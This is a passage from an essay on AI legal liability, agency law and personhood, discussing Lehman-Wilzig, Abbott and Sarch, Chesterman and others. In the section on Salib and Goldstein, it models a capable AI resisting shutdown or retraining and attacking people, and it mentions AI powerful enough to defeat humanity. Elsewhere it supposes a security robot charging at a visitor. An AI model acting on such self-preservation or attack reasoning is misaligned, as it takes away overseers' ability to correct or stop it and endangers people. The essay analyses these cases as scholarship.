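The third model holds the AI itself criminally liable if it performs the forbidden act with the required state of mind. Hallevy argues that most AI algorithms can already analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. That test is too easy, because a spam filter sorts messages this way and nobody thinks it knows that fraud is wrong. Modern language models go much further and can produce detailed explanations of why an act is wrong, but criminal law excuses some people who can recite a rule and cannot understand or control what they are doing. A prosecutor would also have to prove the robot's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, from the inner workings of a system that even its maker may not be able to interpret.

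Abbott and Sarch think the best case for punishing an AI is one where no human is to blame. They imagine a program that buys course materials for new Harvard students. It reads students' online discussions of engineering projects and unexpectedly learns to order radioactive material. It has the material shipped to their housing, and students die. The programmers and the university had all taken reasonable care. Nobody would be guilty under Hallevy's first two models, so either the program is guilty or there is no crime.

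But it is hard to say what sentencing a machine would accomplish. Swiss police came close to arresting a program in 2015, when they seized Random Darknet Shopper, which had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week for an art exhibition. They also seized its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. A fine would have no effect on such a program, because it owns no property. Destroying it resembles the death penalty, but Bar News observes that this is unlikely to have a comparable effect on a machine with no will to live. Retraining seems more promising than either, though developers routinely retrain models that have done nothing wrong.

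In considering whether an AI can be punished, Abbott and Sarch start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition, by which punishment must involve pain or something else "normally considered unpleasant". One reply is that a prisoner who enjoys prison is still being punished, so punishment cannot depend on how it feels to the offender. Perhaps the sentence only has to set back the offender's interests. Philippa Foot thought that things can be good or bad for a plant because it has a characteristic way of living and growing, and an AI has functions that deletion would end. Joel Feinberg had argued earlier that real interests require beliefs and desires. If Foot's broader sense of "interest" is enough, a court can punish a robot, but in principle it could also punish a plant.

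Punishing property also hurts its owner. From 1705, Virginia paid owners the value of any slave its courts executed, partly so that owners would not hide slaves from prosecution. Abbott and Sarch call the harm to innocent owners "spillover". They answer that sending a parent to prison harms the children too, and that courts could choose narrower remedies than destruction. But a robot's sentence would be effective mostly because of spillover. If scrapping one robot makes other warehouse owners more careful, it does so because they don't want to lose their own robots.

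Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI, but that doing so would require radical changes to the law. They conclude that civil liability, with modest changes to the criminal law for people, would work better. This seems right, because a court can encourage warehouse operators to be careful by making them pay damages, without convicting a machine. Pagallo, following Floridi and J. W. Sanders, distinguishes accountability from responsibility. Under this distinction, engineers can identify a robot as the source of the harm and modify, disconnect or delete it without blaming it.

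### Agents

A legal agent acts for another person, the principal, and can bind that person in law. Lehman-Wilzig distinguishes agents from servants by how much the employer controls. A butler, as a servant, dresses his master the way the master likes, while an airline pilot, as an agent, decides how to fly a passenger to another city. He expected machines to move from being servants to being agents as they became more autonomous.

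Lawyers draw a similar line between employees and independent contractors. An employer is usually liable for a careless employee, but a customer is usually not liable for a careless contractor, largely because the customer doesn't control how the work is done. If machines made the move that Lehman-Wilzig expected, their users could therefore become less liable just as the machines became harder to control. In his own example of this, an airline pays for a crash caused by pilot error because the pilot is its employee, and the passengers owe nothing.

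On page 451 of the 1981 article, Lehman-Wilzig argues more boldly that the law already has a category "tailor-made" for the humanoid, that of the agent. Drawing on two legal textbooks, he says that common law treats an agent as "a sort of tool for his principal". The agent may be a slave, an infant or insane, and need not formally accept the role. It is enough that the principal tells him to act and that he can do the job.

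Lehman-Wilzig is right that an agent needs little legal capacity. A twelve-year-old sent out with her father's money can buy groceries on his behalf, although a contract of her own might not bind her. But a child is a person, and modern American law generally requires an agent to be a person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law. The point about acceptance was already doubtful in 1981. The American Law Institute's Restatement of 1958, an influential summary of the case law, included the agent's consent in its definition of agency, as does the current version. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) stresses that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control and software does not.

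The objection about consent may be the weaker of the two, because courts usually judge agreement by outward signs, and a language model will readily write that it agrees. The requirement of personhood is firmer, but legislators could drop it, since Roman slaves made contracts for their masters without being legal persons. The effects of dropping the requirement matter more than whether it can be dropped.

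If the warehouse company told an AI agent to spend no more than $5,000 on supplies and it ordered $60,000 worth of floodlights, the company might still have to pay. A human buyer would have had no actual authority to place that order. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that actual authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, even if nobody spelled it out. No reasonable buyer would understand $5,000 to mean $60,000. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also describes ostensible authority, which arises when a principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. If the company had always paid for large orders from the same account, the supplier would have a good case.

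If it had not, the supplier could normally sue the human buyer for claiming authority he lacked, but with an AI agent there is nobody to sue. *Governing AI Agents* quotes Simon Chesterman's conclusion that agency stops being useful "at precisely the point where AI speed, autonomy, and opacity become most problematic". The older approach, which treats the software as the company's tool, may serve the supplier better. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form contracts even if no human reviewed the terms. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official commentary treats it as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

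A principal has good reason to prefer the view that the agent itself is liable. In 2024, after its website's chatbot had misinformed a grieving customer about discounted fares, Air Canada similarly suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

Chesterman's objection has less force when a machine injures somebody, because an employer can be liable for an accident even when the employee went beyond their instructions. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival and overturned the rival's bus. His employer had expressly told its drivers not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he was doing the job he was hired for, though in a forbidden way. The security robot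 did much the same when it cleared the loading bay by charging at the visitor. If a human guard had done this, the warehouse company would almost certainly be liable, and the guard might be prosecuted as well. The company could also be liable for its own negligence in supervising the guard, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes from liability for the guard's actions.

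Writers disagree about how greater autonomy affects the comparison between a machine and an agent. *Governing AI Agents* suggests that agency might be a continuum, with a stronger case for applying its rules as an AI agent becomes more autonomous. *Machines Without Principals* asks whether a fully autonomous machine can fairly be called anybody's agent. Both have a point, because a machine needs some autonomy before anyone can delegate a decision to it, but one that chose its own projects would have no principal in any useful sense. The warehouse robot is well short of that, since the company assigned its task and could have withdrawn it.

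The remaining obstacle is that an employer is liable only for a tort, and a robot cannot commit one. To get round this, experts advising the European Commission proposed in 2019 that a business using an autonomous machine for work a human helper would otherwise do should be liable as it would have been for the human. The visitor would then have to show that a human guard who drove at her as the robot did would have committed a tort. She would not have to prove what the robot understood or whether it had agreed to work there.

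## Does liability lead to legal personhood?

Lehman-Wilzig expected the law to move through his legal categories in order, from treating the robot as property to treating it as "a fully legally responsible entity in its own right", words that Harris quotes from the 1981 article. In that final category, the visitor with the broken hip would sue the security robot itself.

Lehman-Wilzig starts from the idea that machines gain their powers gradually. The law has raised the legal status of a kind of property before. The slave "gradually assumed a more 'human' legal character", and he thought the humanoid might do the same as its intellect approached ours. In his view, a court that treats a machine as a dangerous animal has already credited it with something like a mind. He calls this the most critical step in the passage that McNally and Inayatullah quote from pages 448-449. After it, he thought,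 further change would be "inevitable", and the law would move through the remaining categories as robots grew more capable.

Machines have gained their powers gradually, but not in the order this argument requires. Lehman-Wilzig's categories rise from an animal that moves about, to people who partly understand what they are doing, to an agent who can do an adult's job. Language models could explain the law of negligence before robots could reliably load a dishwasher, so AI is near the top of the scale for some purposes and near the bottom for others.

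Legislators haven't moved closer to granting legal personhood as machines have become more capable, either. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (Chesterman, *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, 2020). In October 2020, when AI was considerably more capable, the Parliament said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The 2024 product liability directive then classed software as a product.

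Slaves' legal position improved at some times and worsened at others. Roman emperors limited a master's power to kill his slaves. In 1782 Virginia made it easier for owners to free their slaves, but in 1806 it required most people freed after that to leave the state within a year. American slavery ended through a civil war and a constitutional amendment, not because judges had moved slaves from one legal category to the next. A slave could also stand trial for a crime without becoming any freer. Above all, slaves had always been human beings, and the law was wrong about them. Anyone who compares machines to slaves still has to show that the law is wrong about machines too.

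### Elephants and companies

Keepers have been liable for harm their animals do since Exodus, and no animal has become a legal person as a result. In 2014 a New York appeal court refused to recognise Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage, as a legal person. Campaigners had sought a writ of habeas corpus for him, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The judges reasoned that rights go together with duties, and that nobody can hold a chimpanzee legally accountable for what it does.

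This reasoning has an obvious weakness, because babies have rights but no duties, as Eugene Fahey, a judge on the state's highest court, pointed out in 2018. Even if the reasoning is right, it gives Lehman-Wilzig only limited support. A robot that could understand its duties and pay its own debts would pass the test that Tommy failed, but making the warehouse company pay for its robot's harm doesn't show that the robot can understand duties or pay debts.

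The same court ruled in 2022 on Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Happy had once used a mirror to find and touch a mark on her own head, which is far better evidence of self-recognition than Grey Walter's robot tortoises gave. The judges accepted that elephants are intelligent but decided, five to two, that habeas corpus protects only human beings. Liebman (2026) observes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that courts in such cases repeatedly tell campaigners to take their arguments to the legislature.

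Although other courts have refused, in 2016 a judge in Argentina recognised a chimpanzee called Cecilia as a nonhuman legal person and ordered her move from a zoo to a sanctuary. The judge did so out of concern for Cecilia's welfare, and liability for harm done by chimpanzees played no part in the decision.

Companies became legal persons without having to pass through the categories of animal, slave and child. In 1819 the US Supreme Court described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", and the judges did not need to suppose that it was conscious. Legislators made companies into persons so that a business could keep one legal identity while its shareholders came and went. Chesterman adds that temples in India and a river in New Zealand are legal persons too. They did not have to pass through those categories either.

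Having a mind does not make an animal a legal person in New York, and companies are legal persons without one. This is hard to reconcile with the view that once the law recognises consciousness, it must keep extending legal status towards personhood.

Part of the disagreement is about what "person" means. Liebman describes two leading theories. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. A robot that owed the visitor damages would be a person by definition, and the question would be whether to impose that debt on it. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate capacities, such as being liable or holding fundamental rights, and a robot might have one without the rest. On both theories, a rule that makes the warehouse company pay leaves the robot with no legal status.

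### What would personhood be for?

Chesterman distinguishes two kinds of reason for recognising something as a legal person. A reason is instrumental if recognition would be useful, perhaps because it would give victims somebody to sue, and inherent if the thing deserves recognition, as human beings do. He finds that writers on AI usually present their case as instrumental while assuming, without saying so, that a machine earns the status by becoming like us.

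Lehman-Wilzig's argument begins with the practical question of who answers for harm and ends with consciousness and free will, but these are separate issues. If robots did have minds that deserved respect, this would matter even if they never hurt anyone. If the aim is to compensate injured people, what matters is whether making the robot a legal person would help them get compensation, not whether it has a mind.

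Making the robot a legal person probably wouldn't help whoever it harms. Chesterman notes that damages are worth something only if the wrongdoer can own property. A central fund could pay on the robot's behalf, but that would amount to insurance. A fund of the robot's own would have the same weakness as the *peculium*, since the warehouse company could keep it small. Chesterman also shares Floridi's worry that personhood would move responsibility away from those who bear it now.

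Companies already protect their investors in this way, and the law tolerates it because it encourages investment. As safeguards, a company must usually warn outsiders by putting "Ltd" or something similar in its name, and a court can occasionally make the owners pay its debts. Chesterman thinks courts could develop a similar remedy for AI, but finds this odd because an AI that its owner can manipulate to escape liability is probably not independent enough to deserve a separate legal identity.

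Machines might also acquire a legal identity indirectly, through company law. Chesterman describes an idea from the law professor Shawn Bayern, who thinks American law may allow a company with no human members. A person would set up a limited liability company, make an AI system a member and then resign. Chesterman calls this a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law. If it worked, though, an AI could own property and make contracts through the company without any judge asking whether it was conscious.

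### Giving machines rights first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a very different instrumental case. They want to give some future AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, because they think this would make people safer. The systems they have in mind need not be conscious, but would outperform people at most economically valuable work and pursue goals their makers did not want.

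At present, a company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. A capable AI therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

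Threatening the AI with punishment would do little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe. A peace treaty would be unreliable too, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing time. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 bargains each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that people could not simply destroy it or threaten to.

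The result depends heavily on how patient the parties are. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. They say that including it would generally just mean more bargains were needed, but that is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each bargain is worth 1% less to the parties than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300, far less than attacking. The payoffs are illustrative, and real bargains might be worth far more compared with a war. But an AI that expected its maker to replace it next year would have little reason to be patient.

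Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack also remains a stable outcome. If each side is sure that the other will attack, trade looks foolish. They suggest granting the rights before the machines are dangerous, to show that people mean to cooperate.

Lehman-Wilzig expected responsibility to bring machines a higher status. Salib and Goldstein propose giving them the status first, because an AI without rights has "nothing to gain from following the rules" and so nothing to lose by breaking them. Once an AI owns something, a court can fine it. This partly answers the difficulty of punishing a machine with no property, but a fine will deter an AI only if it wants the money for something.

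A rich AI might also be more dangerous, so Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to its rights, such as bans on improving its own abilities without human oversight and on buying weapons or political influence. They admit that these duties would not restrain an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself. Courts would also have trouble identifying who owns the money and who owes it. A company has a registered name and accounts, but one AI model may run as thousands of copies, and a court would have to decide which copies held the assets and which were responsible for the debts.

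### The lecture on rights

In 1981 Lehman-Wilzig discussed the rights of machines mostly in footnotes. Harris found one on whether shooting a humanoid would be murder and another on whether robots might one day vote, but no expression of moral concern for the machines themselves. Lehman-Wilzig made rights his main subject only in a lecture he gave in Florida in December 2006 and published the next year. In it he called them "the other side of the coin" from culpability.

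Making a robot liable for harm would not give it legal rights under the test McNally and Inayatullah borrow from Christopher Stone, a lawyer who proposed legal rights for trees and rivers. Under this test, something has legal rights if it can bring a case itself, the court takes account of the injury to it, and it benefits from the result. Suppose a burglar wrecks the security robot. The warehouse company decides whether to sue, the court counts the company's loss, and the company receives the money. All three would stay the same if the robot were liable for the injury to the visitor's hip.

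The lecture favours granting rights by degrees. Lehman-Wilzig (2007) was encouraged by a Spanish proposal to give great apes certain human rights, which a parliamentary committee endorsed in 2008, though this did not make it law. He noticed that the apes had not demanded anything. In most struggles for civil rights, and in most robot stories, the oppressed rise up against those above them, but here people were campaigning for another species. He hoped that if people granted rights to machines in the same way, there would be no robot uprising.

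But Lehman-Wilzig (2007) saw a danger in his own scheme. If rights depend on intelligence or self-awareness, he warned, a machine that surpassed us could argue that it deserved more rights than we do, or that we deserved fewer. This is a good objection to a sliding scale, though not to every way of granting rights in stages. The law makes children wait for the vote, but it doesn't give unusually intelligent adults extra votes. If rights stop increasing at an ordinary adult's level, a superior machine has no claim to more. But that limit might not restrain a machine powerful enough to ignore the law.

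Lehman-Wilzig also advised legislators to wait. He contrasted legal systems in which rulers design the law with the Jewish and English traditions, in which, as he described them, people first settle into a practice and the law then follows. He thought the public would accept rights for machines only after living with the machines, and that legislating too early would cause a backlash. He was optimistic because people readily treat machines as if they were alive, as many owners did with Sony's robot dog, AIBO.

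That readiness is a poor guide to what a machine deserves. People confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, and a manufacturer can design a robot to be lovable. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the 1981 claim, because warning about a backlash has little point if the outcome is inevitable. McNally and Inayatullah gave a more believable account of how change might happen, adapted from the political scientist Neal Milner. People start to see a group as rational, supporters develop a case for its rights, and they then organise and find lawyers. Each stage depends on people's efforts, and any of them can fail.

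Lehman-Wilzig returned to autonomous machines in *The Israel-Iran War*, a newspaper-style column from 2026. His worry there was more immediate, that armies will let AI decide whom to kill without human supervision.

### Legislators who refuse

American states began to bar legal personhood for machines before any of them had given a machine rights. In 2022 Idaho barred personhood for artificial intelligence, animals, the environment and inanimate objects. Liebman reports that Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the bill, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. In 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for a similar list. Walt Brooks, who sponsored the Utah law, said that it identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it", but companies are still legal persons in Utah.

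Other states have also considered denying AI legal personhood. A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied personhood even to corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from owning property or marrying.

Liebman opposes these laws but thinks such a reaction is "virtually inevitable" as campaigns for animals, nature and AI continue. This is nearly the opposite of Lehman-Wilzig's prediction, but it deserves some of the same caution, because only two states had passed an outright ban when Liebman wrote, and a later legislature could repeal one. Linda Halsey has already argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies run by AI systems.

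Under these laws, the warehouse company's robot can't be a person in Idaho or Utah, but the visitor can still sue the company, the maker or the installer. Legislators there have ruled out the last step of Lehman-Wilzig's sequence and left ordinary liability in place.

### Was the article a precursor?

"Frankenstein Unbound" came early, but the idea of robots with rights was older. Harris notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964. Lehman-Wilzig added the detailed comparison with existing legal categories.

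Harris counted seven citations of "Frankenstein Unbound" before 2007 and 78 by 2021. In 1988, McNally and Inayatullah called it a "landmark article" and quoted it at great length. They used it to support a bolder forecast, that there was a strong possibility of robots having rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. Citations rose later as academic interest in the whole subject grew, and some were only passing mentions.

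Solum's 1992 essay reached far more readers, with 628 citations by 2021. He separated two questions that Lehman-Wilzig had run together. One was whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for somebody else. The other was whether it should have constitutional rights for its own sake. Solum did not cite Lehman-Wilzig, which Harris suggests is unsurprising because Solum was a law professor writing in a law review and Lehman-Wilzig was a political scientist writing in a journal for futurists.

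Similar comparisons in later work are not enough to establish that the 1981 article influenced it. In 1983 Marshal Willick, a practising lawyer, also compared intelligent machines with slaves, children and people with intellectual disabilities. Anyone looking for precedents for a being with less than full legal status would soon have thought of the same ones.
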